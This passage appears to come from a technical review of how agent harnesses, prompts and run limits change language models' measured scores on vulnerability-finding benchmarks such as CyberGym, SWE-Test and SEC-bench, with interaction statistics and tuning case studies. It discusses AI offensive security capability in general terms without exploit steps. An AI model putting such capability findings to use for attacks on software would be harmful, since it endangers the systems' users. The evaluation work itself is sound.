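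| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Maker's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.0% | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 35.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | – |

All five models that ran in both Claude Code and Terminus 2 did much better in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost the least by moving to Terminus 2, 14 points, while GLM-5.2 lost 32. The effect of replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GLM-5.2 is therefore:

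- in Claude Code, 41.7 − 35.0 = +6.7 points
- in Terminus 2, 10.0 − 20.7 = −10.7 points

The interaction is −10.7 − 6.7 = −17.4 points. We can estimate its standard error from the variances of the four pass rates, each p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of valid trials. Three of the rates are consistent with 60 trials, and the fourth, 20.7%, is consistent with 12 passes in 58. The variances are about 37.9, 40.5, 28.3 and 15.0 squared percentage points. They sum to 121.7, so the standard error is about 11.0 points. The 95% interval for the interaction runs from about −39 to 4 points, which includes zero.

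The true standard error is probably smaller, because all four combinations faced the same tasks and those tasks varied greatly in difficulty. In Claude Code with feedback, every model passed every task from the Mbed TLS and Vorbis libraries, and none passed any from the Solidity compiler. If the results of the four combinations had an average correlation of about 0.35, the interaction would be barely significant, but checking this would require the results for each task.

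A reversal in the ranking is harder to establish than an interaction, because one model must truly be better in the first harness and worse in the second. GLM-5.2 led in Claude Code by only 25 passes to 21, a difference smaller than its standard error. The two models may be equally good in Claude Code, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro better in Terminus 2. Without feedback, GLM-5.2 led in both harnesses, by 26.7% to 8.3% in Claude Code and 6.9% to 2.0% in Terminus 2.

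### Rankings in other crossed experiments

Two vulnerability experiments from 2025 found steadier rankings. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in three harnesses on 80 vulnerabilities in web software. With one attempt, GPT-4.1 ranked first, Claude Sonnet 4 second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third in all three harnesses. GPT-4.1 led Claude Sonnet 4 by three vulnerabilities in one harness and by two in each of the others. With three attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-4.1 in OpenHands by only two vulnerabilities, 18 to 16, and still trailed it in the other two harnesses. The ranking thus depends on the number of attempts as well as the harness.

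*SEC-bench* (2025) also crossed three models with three harnesses on 80 real vulnerabilities. At writing PoCs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in two harnesses and tied for first in the third. It beat OpenAI's o3-mini by two tasks in SWE-agent and three in OpenHands, but in Aider each model solved only one. The gap closed in Aider because scores near zero leave little room for a difference between models. This floor effect can shrink a lead without reversing it, so a smaller gap need not mean that the harness suits the weaker model.

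The models differed more in *SEC-bench*'s patching tasks. Moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands reduced o3-mini's successes from 25 to 10, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 27 to 25. The table compares this interaction with others, including one from Li and colleagues, who tested each of five models in four harnesses on three sets of general computer tasks. The standard errors are calculated as if the four model-harness combinations were independent samples.

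| Study and task | Models compared | Effect in each harness | Interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, locating vulnerabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash minus GLM-5.2 | OpenHands +16.1, Claude Code −3.2 | 19.4 points | 12 points |
| Shi and colleagues, reaching branches | GLM-5.2 minus DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code +6.7, Terminus 2 −10.7 | 17.4 points | 11 points |
| *SEC-bench*, patching | Claude 3.7 Sonnet minus o3-mini | OpenHands +18.8, SWE-agent +2.5 | 16.3 points | 10 points |
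| Li and colleagues, command-line tasks | Claude Opus 5 minus GPT-6 Astra | OpenHands +7.9, PI −30.2 | 38.1 points | 12 points |

The first three interactions are each about 1.6 times their standard error, and they stand out partly because they are among the largest in their grids. A grid of three models and three harnesses contains nine two-by-two comparisons, and the largest of nine will often look notable by chance.

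The interaction between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is about three times its standard error. The grid allows 60 such comparisons per benchmark, so there was up to an 11% chance of seeing one this large somewhere in it without any real interaction. The evidence is probably stronger than this suggests, because every cell used the same tasks. Even in this case, only half of the reversal is well supported, since GPT-6 Astra's lead in PI, 38 tasks to 19 out of 63, is far too large to be chance, but Claude Opus 5's lead in OpenHands, 36 to 31, could be chance.

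*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran every combination four times, which reduces the effect of any single lucky run. On 45 software-repair tasks, MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview by 62.8% to 32.2% in the OpenCode harness but lost by 30.6% to 36.1% in Codex. The interaction is 36 points, with a standard error between 7 and 14 points, depending on how similar the repeat runs were. Again, only the larger lead, M3's in OpenCode, is convincing.

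Rankings can also stay the same when the harness changes. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code kept the same order on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in their makers' harnesses and in OpenCode. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules using four models, five harnesses and 156 cases per combination, but its test for an interaction between model and harness was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

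A larger experiment on vulnerability discovery would be affordable. With pass rates like those in SWE-Test, detecting an interaction of 17 points with 80% probability would take about 190 tasks per cell, or fewer with a paired analysis. CyberGym has more than enough tasks, and *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) already runs several combinations of model and harness. Running two models in two harnesses on 200 tasks would take 800 runs and cost about $1,600 at CyberGym's original $2 per task.

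### What the logs explain

A harness can end a run over an error that another harness would let the model fix. OpenHands stops after a model repeats the same failing action several times. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept requesting a file edit without supplying the new text. Kimi K3 avoided the problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, and got its own best score there on all three benchmarks. In *SEC-bench*, badly formatted patches account for 62% of OpenHands' patching failures, while Aider, which produces patches with the version-control program Git, had no such failures.

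A harness's handling of timeouts can also help some models more than others. PI has no default time limit on commands, so a program that hangs can block the run until the task's deadline. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands, and its best scores on two of the three benchmarks came in PI. Kimi K3 once made the same mistake in PI and in openJiuwen, starting an image editor without telling it to quit. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and the model worked out the cause and passed. In PI, the model got no response and failed at the 40-minute deadline. Malformed files often make programs hang, so this difference could matter a great deal in a search for vulnerabilities.

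The number of tool calls explains much less. In SWE-Test, Kimi-K2.6 made a median of 242.5 calls per task in Terminus 2 and checked its input 25.5 times. In its maker's harness, Kimi Code, it made 68 calls and 4 checks but passed ten tasks, compared with one in Terminus 2. Qwen3.7-Max made fewer calls in Terminus 2 than in its maker's harness, Qwen Coder, and also did worse in Terminus 2. Shi and colleagues conclude that harnesses differ in how well they turn a model's actions into successful inputs, but their counts don't show why Terminus 2 does this less well.

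Kimi-K2.6's score in Terminus 2 also comes from only about 27 valid trials, judging by its one pass and 3.7% pass rate. The number is this low because Shi and colleagues exclude trials that returned no score. If the harness caused the missing scores, excluding them makes the harness look better than it was.

Failed commands are not a reliable sign of a bad match either. In VulnGym, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far more failed actions in OpenHands than in the other two harnesses, especially early on, but it located the most advisories there. A model can also end a run normally without having done the work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K2.7 ended normally in all 400 of its attempts at simulated office work in Codex but scored an average of 12 out of 100. In OpenCode it ended normally in 88% of attempts and scored 70.

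Some harnesses limit every model. DeepSec's pattern matching, which runs before any model, passed on a relevant file for only 56 of the 108 vulnerabilities in the experiment by Tal and colleagues, so even a perfect model would have missed many of the rest. Claude Code's security-review command tells the model to ignore one class of vulnerability and to report two others only when extremely confident. Opus 5 found 9 of the 20 vulnerabilities in those classes with this command and 16 with a general audit prompt. A model that is unusually good at finding such vulnerabilities would lose much of its advantage under the command's instructions. (All five authors work for Snyk, which sells a competing scanner.)

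Models also fail at different stages, so a harness has to address different problems for each. In SWE-Test with Claude Code and feedback, Kimi-K3 reached the function containing the branch in only 31 of 60 tasks but passed 21 of them. GLM-5.1 reached the function in 49 tasks but passed only 14 of them. Better code search might therefore help Kimi-K3 more, and more detailed feedback might help GLM-5.1 more, though nobody has tested either change. Galea Curmi and Wilde found, however, that a fuller prompt with a map of the program's function calls increased the number of findings from three cheaper models but not from GPT-5.5.

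### The same harness for all, or the best for each

A fair comparison could give both models the same harness, or give each model the harness that suits it best. The first rule gives the model effect in one chosen harness. The second compares the highest score that each model reaches in any of the harnesses tested, which in the notation of the first section is

max over h of Y(m2, h, b) − max over h of Y(m1, h, b).

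On the command-line tasks, comparing the models in a common harness gives anything from an 8-point lead for Claude Opus 5 to a 30-point lead for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the harness. Comparing each model in its best harness puts them almost level, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 36 in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra scoring 38 in PI. In SWE-Test with feedback, every model did best in Claude Code, so the two comparisons give the same ranking if Claude Code is the common harness. If Terminus 2 is the common harness, they rank GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro differently.

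The same-harness rule shows the effect of changing only the model. It is the right choice for a team replacing the model in a running system, provided the test uses that system's harness. It also suits research into what a new model contributes in one stated harness.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) argues for a simple common harness with no model-specific code, because commercial harnesses change between releases and nobody can reproduce an old score after an update. To check for bias, it reports how often its tool format caused a request to fail. The harness rejected 3.3% of requests across 14 models, and three models from other companies had fewer rejections than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This check can detect a format that one model can't use, but it can't show that the harness is neutral. PI is also a simple harness, yet GPT-6 Astra did best there on the command-line tasks while Claude Opus 5 did worst.

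The best-harness rule shows what each model can achieve once someone has found a harness that suits it. A company choosing between complete systems needs this comparison, with the cost of each system included. Anyone estimating what a new model would let attackers do also needs it, because attackers can pick whichever harness works best.

Using each maker's own harness is a convenient substitute, but it can badly understate a model's ability. Kimi-K2.6 passed 21 of 60 SWE-Test tasks in Claude Code and 10 in Kimi Code, while Qwen3.7-Max passed 18 in Claude Code and 8 in Qwen Coder. Each gap is a little over twice its standard error. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but that Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. A maker's harness can still produce much better results than a standard one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues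 cite scores of 55.4% in Claude Code and 45.9% in a standard harness for Claude Opus 4.5 on a software-repair benchmark.

Luck also inflates a model's best score across harnesses. If a model had the same 14% chance of locating each of VulnGym's 31 advisories in all three harnesses, it would locate 4.4 on average, but its best score of the three would average about 6. The inflation is larger for a model tested in more harnesses. To avoid this, an experimenter can test each model in the same number of harnesses, choose its best harness on one set of tasks and report its score in that harness on another set.

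An organisation that uses many models may want one harness that suits them all reasonably well. For each model and benchmark, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues counted the credit earned in runs that ended normally and divided it by the model's best result in any harness. They averaged these ratios over six benchmarks, then took the geometric mean across three models, which penalises a harness that works badly for one of them. OpenCode scored 87.5 out of 100, ahead of Pi at 77.1, Codex at 73.6 and DeepAgents at 64.2. They also held out each model in turn, chose a harness using the other two, and checked it on the third. They picked OpenCode every time, and it was the best harness for two of the held-out models and 2.7 points behind the best for the other. None of the six benchmarks involved finding vulnerabilities, so a security team would have to repeat the comparison on its own tasks.

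## Harnesses and prompts tuned to one model

A prompt that a developer has revised to fix one model's failures may favour that model, as the first section explained. Tools, stopping rules and the choice of harness can favour a model in the same way.

### How a harness comes to favour a model

A harness can become tuned to one model without anyone intending it. A developer runs Model A on practice tasks, changes a prompt or tool to prevent its most common failure, and keeps the change only if Model A's score rises. After a few weeks of this, the developer swaps in Model B and changes nothing else.

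Suppose that two models start with the same score and the developer tries 20 changes, each of which raises or lowers a model's score by 2 points with equal probability. The developer keeps the ten that help Model A, which gains 20 points. If a change's effect on one model is independent of its effect on the other, about five of those ten will help Model B and five will hurt it, so Model B gains nothing on average and ends up 20 points behind. If every change affects both models in the same way, Model B also gains 20 points. In general, if the effects on the two models have a correlation of ρ, Model B gains 20ρ points on average and ends up 20(1 − ρ) points behind Model A.

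Some of Model A's measured gain will also be luck, because the developer keeps changes that happened to do well on the practice tasks. The gain from luck disappears on new tasks, but the gain from tuning the harness to Model A remains, so testing on new tasks can't show whether a harness favours the model it was developed with.

Choosing between finished harnesses by one model's score has a similar effect, though usually a smaller one because there are fewer options. CyberGym, for example, chose OpenHands based on GPT-4.1's scores. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared its own harness, PACEagent, with an existing one, CAI, on simulated attacks against web applications. PACEagent scored 65% higher, and the paper concluded that it was the more effective harness. In that comparison, however, both harnesses ran only with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also came first among the seven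 models tested in PACEagent.

PACEagent used 28% more tokens than CAI. This makes little difference with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a context window of 200,000 tokens, but Qwen3-32B has only 32,000 and the two DeepSeek models have 64,000. Liu and colleagues report that the DeepSeek and Qwen models often exceeded their context windows and stopped. A comparison of the two harnesses using one of those models might have favoured CAI.

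A harness can also keep instructions that compensated for an older model's weakness. Suppose that Model A often reported crashes that had not happened, so the developer told it to run every file three times before answering. A successor that checks its work anyway then uses three turns where one would be enough. The successor does worse than it would without the instruction, even though nobody tuned the harness against it.

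### Tuning on 50 tasks

depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes deliberate tuning in unusual detail. The company, which sells an automated security system, raised its success rate on CyberGym to about 53%, when the best published figure was about 28%. It developed the system on 50 of the benchmark's tasks and reports the success rate after each main change.

| Change | Success rate on the 50 tasks |
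|---|---|
| Basic harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 22% |
| Same harness with GPT-5 | 30% |
| Prompt explains how the harness tests each file | almost 38% |
| Model can edit and recompile the program | about 41% |
| A separate agent adds debugging output first | 48% |
| The main agent can hand small jobs to subagents | about 51% |

depthfirst changed the prompt to address a particular failure. The agent would build a plausible file, see that the program didn't crash, decide that the test must be broken and stop looking. depthfirst told it that the program had a sanitizer and would crash on the right input. Success rose by about 8 points, as much as it had from changing the model. A model that never blamed the test would have gained much less from the same change, and depthfirst doesn't say whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did this.

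Similarly, the editing and recompiling tools added only about 3 points at first because the agent mostly ignored them and kept submitting guesses. depthfirst then gave the job of adding debugging output to a separate agent, which added another 7 points. A model that used the tools without prompting might have gained most of those 10 points immediately.

depthfirst credits the model with 8 points and the harness with about 21. But 8 points is four tasks out of 50, less than the standard error of about 9 points if the two sets of results were independent samples. The split also depends on the order of the changes. depthfirst reports no run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the finished harness, so the model effect is known only for the basic one. In the finished harness, it would be zero if Sonnet 4.5 also reached 51%, but 16 points, twice as large as in the basic harness, if Sonnet 4.5 reached 35%.

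When Anthropic reported a CyberGym score of 50% for Claude Opus 4.5, depthfirst added a note saying that gains from better models and better systems are "additive rather than competing". In the terms of the first section, that would mean the interaction is zero. This is a reasonable hope, but testing it would require running Opus 4.5 in both depthfirst's harness and a basic one.

The system did about as well on some 1,320 other CyberGym tasks as on the 50 used for development, so depthfirst had not tuned it only to those 50. In a footnote, the company acknowledges that it tuned the system to CyberGym and warns against comparing it directly with more general systems. It is not known whether depthfirst also tuned the harness to GPT-5.

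### One prompt and four models

The second experiment by Galea Curmi and Wilde shows how differently models can respond to the same prompt change. They ran the DeepSec pipeline on Conduit again, with GPT-5.5, Composer-2.5, GLM-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B. Each model kept its own runner, and only the instructions for the investigation stage changed.

The minimal prompt is a short paragraph that instructs the model to review the source code for vulnerabilities without running anything and to skip generated files. The engineered prompt, which is DeepSec's own, tells the model to think like an attacker, defines severity levels and lists about 27 vulnerability categories. It also explains which protections to look for before reporting a problem and describes subtle ways to bypass login and permission checks.

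Six further conditions added information about the program to the engineered prompt. In the main condition, Galea Curmi and Wilde used CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, to build a call graph, which maps which functions call which. They added the places where a user's input enters and the operations that could be dangerous if that input reached them. The table gives the average number of confirmed security findings over two runs.

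| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

With the minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 found 49.5 more vulnerabilities than GLM-5.1, but with the engineered prompt it found only 15 more. GPT-5.5 also found 7.5 more than Composer-2.5 with the minimal prompt but 5 fewer with the engineered one. Swapping the models under only one prompt would have given a clear result, but the measured gap would have depended heavily on the prompt.

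Two runs per condition are too few for precise figures. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 fell by an average of 34.5 findings, a little over twice the standard error of about 15, which comes from pooling the differences between repeat runs for the three larger models. The first run also found more than the second in 21 of the 24 combinations of these models and conditions, which suggests that something changed between the runs. Comparing the prompts within each run is therefore safer. The gap fell from 52 to 10 in the first run and from 47 to 20 in the second. The change in order between GPT-5.5 and Composer-2.5 is much less certain.

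In the paper's headline result, findings weighted by severity rose by 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5. These figures compare the minimal prompt with the engineered prompt and call graph together, so they don't isolate the call graph's effect. Adding the call graph to the engineered prompt gained 4.5 findings for Gemma and lost 4.5 for Composer-2.5, 6.5 for GPT-5.5 and 29.5 for GLM-5.1. Galea Curmi and Wilde say this in their discussion and their list of limitations.

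The percentages also make the benefit seem to shrink more steadily than it does. With the call-graph prompt instead of the minimal one, Gemma produced 12.5 more findings per run, GLM-5.1 produced 11.5 more and Composer-2.5 produced 14.5 more. These gains are nearly equal, and the percentages fall mainly because the stronger models started from higher totals. Only GPT-5.5 had no average gain, losing 10 findings in one run and gaining 10 in the other.

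### The runs behind the engineered prompt

The run costs are a more serious reason to doubt GLM-5.1's jump from 30.5 to 71.5 findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde reused the engineered-prompt results from their first experiment instead of rerunning that condition. For GLM-5.1, those runs cost $70.80 each, compared with $13.30 for the minimal prompt. All six conditions with added information also used the engineered prompt, but they cost $13 to $24 per run and produced 31.5 to 42 findings. Composer-2.5's engineered-prompt runs also cost about three times as much as its other runs, while GPT-5.5's and Gemma's costs were not unusual.

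GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.1 fell to 15 findings only in the reused runs of the engineered prompt. In the six conditions with added information, the lead was between 38 and 52.5 findings, about the same as with the minimal prompt. Any added information might cancel most of the engineered prompt's benefit for GLM-5.1, but that seems unlikely because the six additions ranged from a list of dangerous operations to excerpts from the project's documentation. The other explanation is that the reused runs differed in something besides the prompt, such as how long the model kept working. The finding that the call graph helped only Gemma depends on the same runs. Repeating the engineered prompt alongside the other conditions would settle both questions, and two more runs of GLM-5.1 would cost about $140 at the original prices.

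The engineered prompt lowered the false-report rate from 10% to 6.5% for GPT-5.5, from 18.4% to 11.2% for Composer-2.5 and from 32.3% to 20.8% for Gemma. But it raised GLM-5.1's rate from 13.3% to 28.4%, or about 24 more false reports per run along with the 41 extra confirmed findings. Part of GLM-5.1's gain may therefore come from reporting more readily, though that alone would not explain why the runs cost five times as much.

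The same tool can affect each model differently, because some models use it much more than others. In one condition, the harness gave the model a small part of the call graph and a tool for looking up the rest. GPT-5.5 used the tool in every batch of files, and GLM-5.1 used it in 55 of 70. Gemma used it in only 6 of 64, sometimes with malformed requests, so its results mostly show the effect of having the tool but not using it. Even GPT-5.5 found fewer vulnerabilities with the tool (77.5) than with the call graph written into the prompt (91).

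Galea Curmi and Wilde also tried the CodeQL information on 21 CyberGym tasks, giving each model the vulnerable file without a description of the bug. Composer-2.5 improved from 17 to 19, GPT-5.5 from 14 to 15, GLM-5.1 from 8 to 10 and Gemma from 4 to 5. All four models improved, but only by one or two tasks each, and the gains don't get smaller as the models get stronger.

### Tuning on one model and testing on another

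*MetaVul*, from October 2026, tests whether tuning a harness with some models also helps others. Ceka and colleagues automate the developer's routine of reading failures and changing the harness, then try the result on models that weren't used in the tuning. The Conduit experiment did not test whether a prompt tuned to one of its four models worked on the others.

The task is narrower than searching a codebase. The model receives one C or C++ function, without tools or the rest of the program, and classifies it as vulnerable or not. Each vulnerable function has a patched counterpart, and a pair counts only if the model labels both versions correctly. A model that labels every function vulnerable scores zero, while one that flips a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right on average.

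The harness begins as a 151-line program that tells the model how to reason about a function and reads its verdict. An optimizing agent running on the same model gets the earlier versions of the harness, with their scores and their right and wrong answers. It writes a new version, which the system tests on 202 pairs, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times. The system keeps every version that no other version beats on both pair accuracy and the ability to name the fault and its location.

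Ceka and colleagues tuned a harness separately on four models and tested the results on 430 new pairs. Among the models used for tuning, Inkling-Small gained 11.9 points, DeepSeek V4 Flash 25.8, Claude Opus 4.6 8.4, and GLM-5.3 5.6. Each tuned harness also helped a model not used for tuning. Claude Opus 5 gained 14.7 points, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 8.4, GLM-4.7 Flash 7.9, and GPT-OSS-120B 4.7.

The average gain was 12.9 points for the models used in tuning and 8.9 for the others. This modest gap may not be an effect of tuning, because the two averages come from different models and the first would be 8.6 without DeepSeek V4 Flash.

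Claude Opus 5 gained more than Opus 4.6 from a harness tuned on Opus 4.6, which is good evidence that a harness built around an older model can help its successor. Opus 5 might still have gained more, say 20 points, from a harness tuned on Opus 5. Measuring how much a model benefits from a harness tuned on it would require that second search, because no model in the experiment was both used for tuning and tested in a harness tuned on another model.

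The changes probably transferred because they corrected a fault that the models shared. The models initially flagged far too many functions, and the harnesses that the search kept reduced false positives by 33% to 60%. In a harness tuned on DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4o got 100 of the 430 pairs right, up from 71 but still slightly worse than random guessing. The share of patched functions it flagged fell from 54% to 33%, but the share of vulnerable ones it caught also fell, from 57% to 43%. The same instructions might hurt a model that already reports too little, such as the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro on Conduit, which had discarded many correct findings.

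Results from judging single functions may not carry over to an agent that works for hours. A harness for judging one function consists mostly of advice on how to reason, which different models can follow equally well. A harness for searching a codebase also has tool formats, time limits and rules for when to stop, and models differed greatly in how they handled these in the logs in the previous section. Ceka and colleagues also cite other work that found a harness can overfit to the model that wrote it.

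### A newer model in an older harness

XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, had early access to Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on open-source applications in which XBOW had previously found vulnerabilities. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* that the new model looked weak at first, because it found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities than its predecessors when XBOW allowed each model a fixed number of responses.

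A limit on the number of responses favored Opus 4.6 over Opus 4.7 because the older model did more with each response. Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 took one small, precise step at a time. When XBOW compared the models by tokens used or by the time their commands took to run, Opus 4.7 was ahead. The limit seemed neutral, but it was enough to favor Opus 4.6 without any instruction tuned to that model.

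Galea Curmi and Wilde cite this as a case in which XBOW had to re-prompt Opus 4.7 to realise its gains, but Ziegler reports that the improvement appeared with the old prompt once XBOW changed the measure. XBOW had only just begun testing a new prompt, which told the model that its number of attempts was limited and encouraged it to do more in each one, and did not yet have a result. With the prompt unchanged, Opus 4.7 was also better than earlier models at logging in to websites. In a related test of 200 cases, it clicked the right button 98.5% of the time, compared with 54.5% for Opus 4.6.

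*PACEbench* may report another case of a newer model doing worse in an existing harness, but its account is contradictory. Liu and colleagues tried both Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in PACEagent and chose Claude 3.7. In an appendix explaining the choice, they write that Claude 4 "outperforms" Claude 3.7, but say in the same sentence that Claude 4 had a lower success rate and completed tasks less efficiently. The next paragraph refers to the superior performance of Claude 3.7. They most likely meant "underperforms". The appendix doesn't give scores, the number of tasks or the specific Claude 4 model.

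Even if Claude 4 did do worse, the cause could be chance or a harness that suited Claude 3.7. On CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4 clearly beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet when both ran in OpenHands. Liu and colleagues left Claude 4 out of the main experiment, partly because of cost, so readers can't check whether it would have done better in CAI.

### Do stronger models need less harness?

Many people who work with these systems expect harnesses to matter less as models improve. They argue that much of a harness compensates for things models do badly, such as planning a search, remembering what they have tried or doubting their own findings, and that stronger models do these things well enough by themselves. If that is right, models look more alike in a detailed harness than in a minimal one, and an old harness may limit a new model's performance.

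Anthropic's experience supports this argument. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.6 quickly found serious vulnerabilities without task-specific tools, custom scaffolding or specialised prompts. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. The simplest methods worked best. But a simple harness that is best for a strong model can also be no worse than other harnesses for a weak one, so a test of the argument has to include weaker models too.

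The security company Netskope also loosened its harness when it moved to a newer model. According to its report *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026), its team first ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 inside a scaffold that the team controlled, then let Claude Mythos Preview decide what to examine and how to prove each bug. This shows that Netskope trusted the newer model with more of the work, but not that the scaffold had become unnecessary, because the model and the harness changed together and the task became harder.

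The experiment on Conduit comes closer to a proper test, because it gave the same prompts to strong and weak models. GPT-5.5 gained little from any of them, which fits the argument. GLM-5.3 found 121 bugs per run with the engineered prompt, so there were more bugs for GPT-5.5 to find. But Composer-2.5 nearly matched GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt and still gained 19 findings from the engineered one, though some of that gain may come from whatever made those runs more expensive. Only GPT-5.5 showed no clear benefit, so the cause could be something particular to that model or to Codex, its runner.

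Other results go against the argument. Claude Opus 5 gained more from *MetaVul*'s tuning than the three other new models, which were all smaller or cheaper. depthfirst raised GPT-5's success rate from 30% to 51% by changing the harness, at a time when GPT-5 was among the best models available. In SWE-Test, moving from Terminus 2 to Claude Code added 32 points for GLM-5.2 and 22 for its predecessor, GLM-5.1.

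The argument is more plausible for some parts of a harness than for others. A strong model may not need a list of 27 kinds of vulnerability or a reminder to keep trying, but it gets a sanitizer report only if the harness runs the program and returns the output. Better models may also make more use of such tools, as GPT-5.5 did with the call-graph lookup. Advice would then matter less as models improve, while access to the running program would matter at least as much as before. An experiment could test this by adding advice and tools separately for several models of different strength. depthfirst added them in turn, but for only one model.

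Each company's position also suits its commercial interests. Anthropic sells models and emphasises how little else they need, while depthfirst sells a system built around models and emphasises the system. Both could be reporting their results accurately, because Anthropic describes how well a strong model does in a simple harness and depthfirst describes how much better a strong model can do in an elaborate one.

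### Detecting a home advantage

The most direct test is to tune one harness on each model and run both models in both. These are invented success rates, with a minimal harness added as a control:

| | Minimal harness | Tuned on Model A | Tuned on Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 50% | 42% |
| Model B | 28% | 38% | 45% |
| Model A's lead | +2 points | +12 points | −3 points |

Model A scores 8 points higher in its own harness than in Model B's, and Model B scores 7 points higher in its own than in Model A's, an average gain of 7.5 points. The sum of the two gains, 15 points, is the interaction between model and harness. Testing both models only in Model A's harness would show Model A ahead by 12 points, but its lead is 5 points when each model uses its own harness. Detecting a 15-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 340 tasks for each combination of model and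 harness, or fewer with a paired analysis.

The comparison is fair only if both models' harnesses are tuned with the same practice tasks, number of rounds and spending. Separate developers or an automatic search such as *MetaVul*'s should tune the two harnesses, because a person who tunes Model A's first will bring what they learned to Model B's. Even an automatic search can give models unequal amounts of tuning. In Ceka and colleagues' experiment, two models had all 15 rounds, GLM-5.3 had 8 because it was no longer improving, and Opus 4.6 had 4 because of limits on the team's subscription.

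A minimal harness is a quicker check when there isn't time to tune two harnesses. If Model A leads by 2 points in the minimal harness and by 12 in the full one, the full harness may be tuned to Model A, though Model A might also just be better at using a good tool. A minimal harness can also favor one model. The simple runner PI, for example, suited GPT-6 Astra far better than Claude Opus 5. The minimal version should keep any tool that the task requires, or all the models may score near zero.

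Testing a harness on held-out models, which nobody used while building it, shows whether an improvement is general. The test works best with models from several companies, because successive models from one company may behave similarly. Opus 5's gain in a harness tuned on Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence about other companies' models than GPT-4o's gain in a harness tuned on DeepSeek V4 Flash. A held-out model can still gain less than it would if the harness were tuned for it, so this test can show that a harness helps new models without showing that it is equally suited to every model.

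If developers recorded which model's failure led to each instruction, an experimenter could more easily remove those instructions one at a time and run both the old model and the new one. If an instruction helps the old model but slows down the new one, the team can delete it before the next model swap.

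## Equal cost, equal time and equal reasoning effort

Even when a harness suits two models equally well, the experimenter has to decide when each run stops. The limit can be on money, time, tokens or turns, and models that use the same amount of one will nearly always use different amounts of the others. An equal dollar budget gives the more expensive model fewer tokens, and an equal time limit gives the slower model fewer steps. In 90 minutes, a model that needs 30 seconds per step can take 180 steps, while one that needs 90 seconds can take 60.

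The same number of tokens can cost far more with one model than with another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets the same token limit for every model when it simulates attacks on company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A team could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

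| Held equal | What still differs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Tokens and time | Which model finds the most bugs for a given price? |
| Time | Steps and money | Which model finds the most bugs before a deadline, such as a software release? |
| Tokens | Money and time | Which model makes better use of the same amount of text? |
| Turns | Work done in each turn | Which model does best in a system that limits turns? |
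| Effort setting | Tokens, money and time | What does a customer get by choosing that setting? |

A quantity held equal may not be quite the same for both models. Companies split text into tokens differently, so a million tokens is not the same amount of text for every model. Prices and speeds also change, and *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark that times agents operating a computer through its screen, notes that its results reflect providers' speeds and prices at the time of the test. A spending cap sets only a maximum, so costs can still differ under the same cap. Under OpenSSF's cap of $30 per trial, finding bugs cost an average of $10.91 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.09 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

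### CyberGym-E2E, from discovery to patch

CyberGym-E2E, released in June 2026, shows how much the choice of limit can matter. It has 920 known vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects, mostly written in C and C++. The model receives the source code and the tools to build the program, but no description of the bug. It has to find a vulnerability, write a PoC and write a patch, and it can test both as it works. The grading has four stages:

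1. The PoC crashes the unpatched program.
2. The model's patch stops that crash.
3. The patched program still passes the project's own tests.
4. The patch also stops the crash from the benchmark's known PoC.

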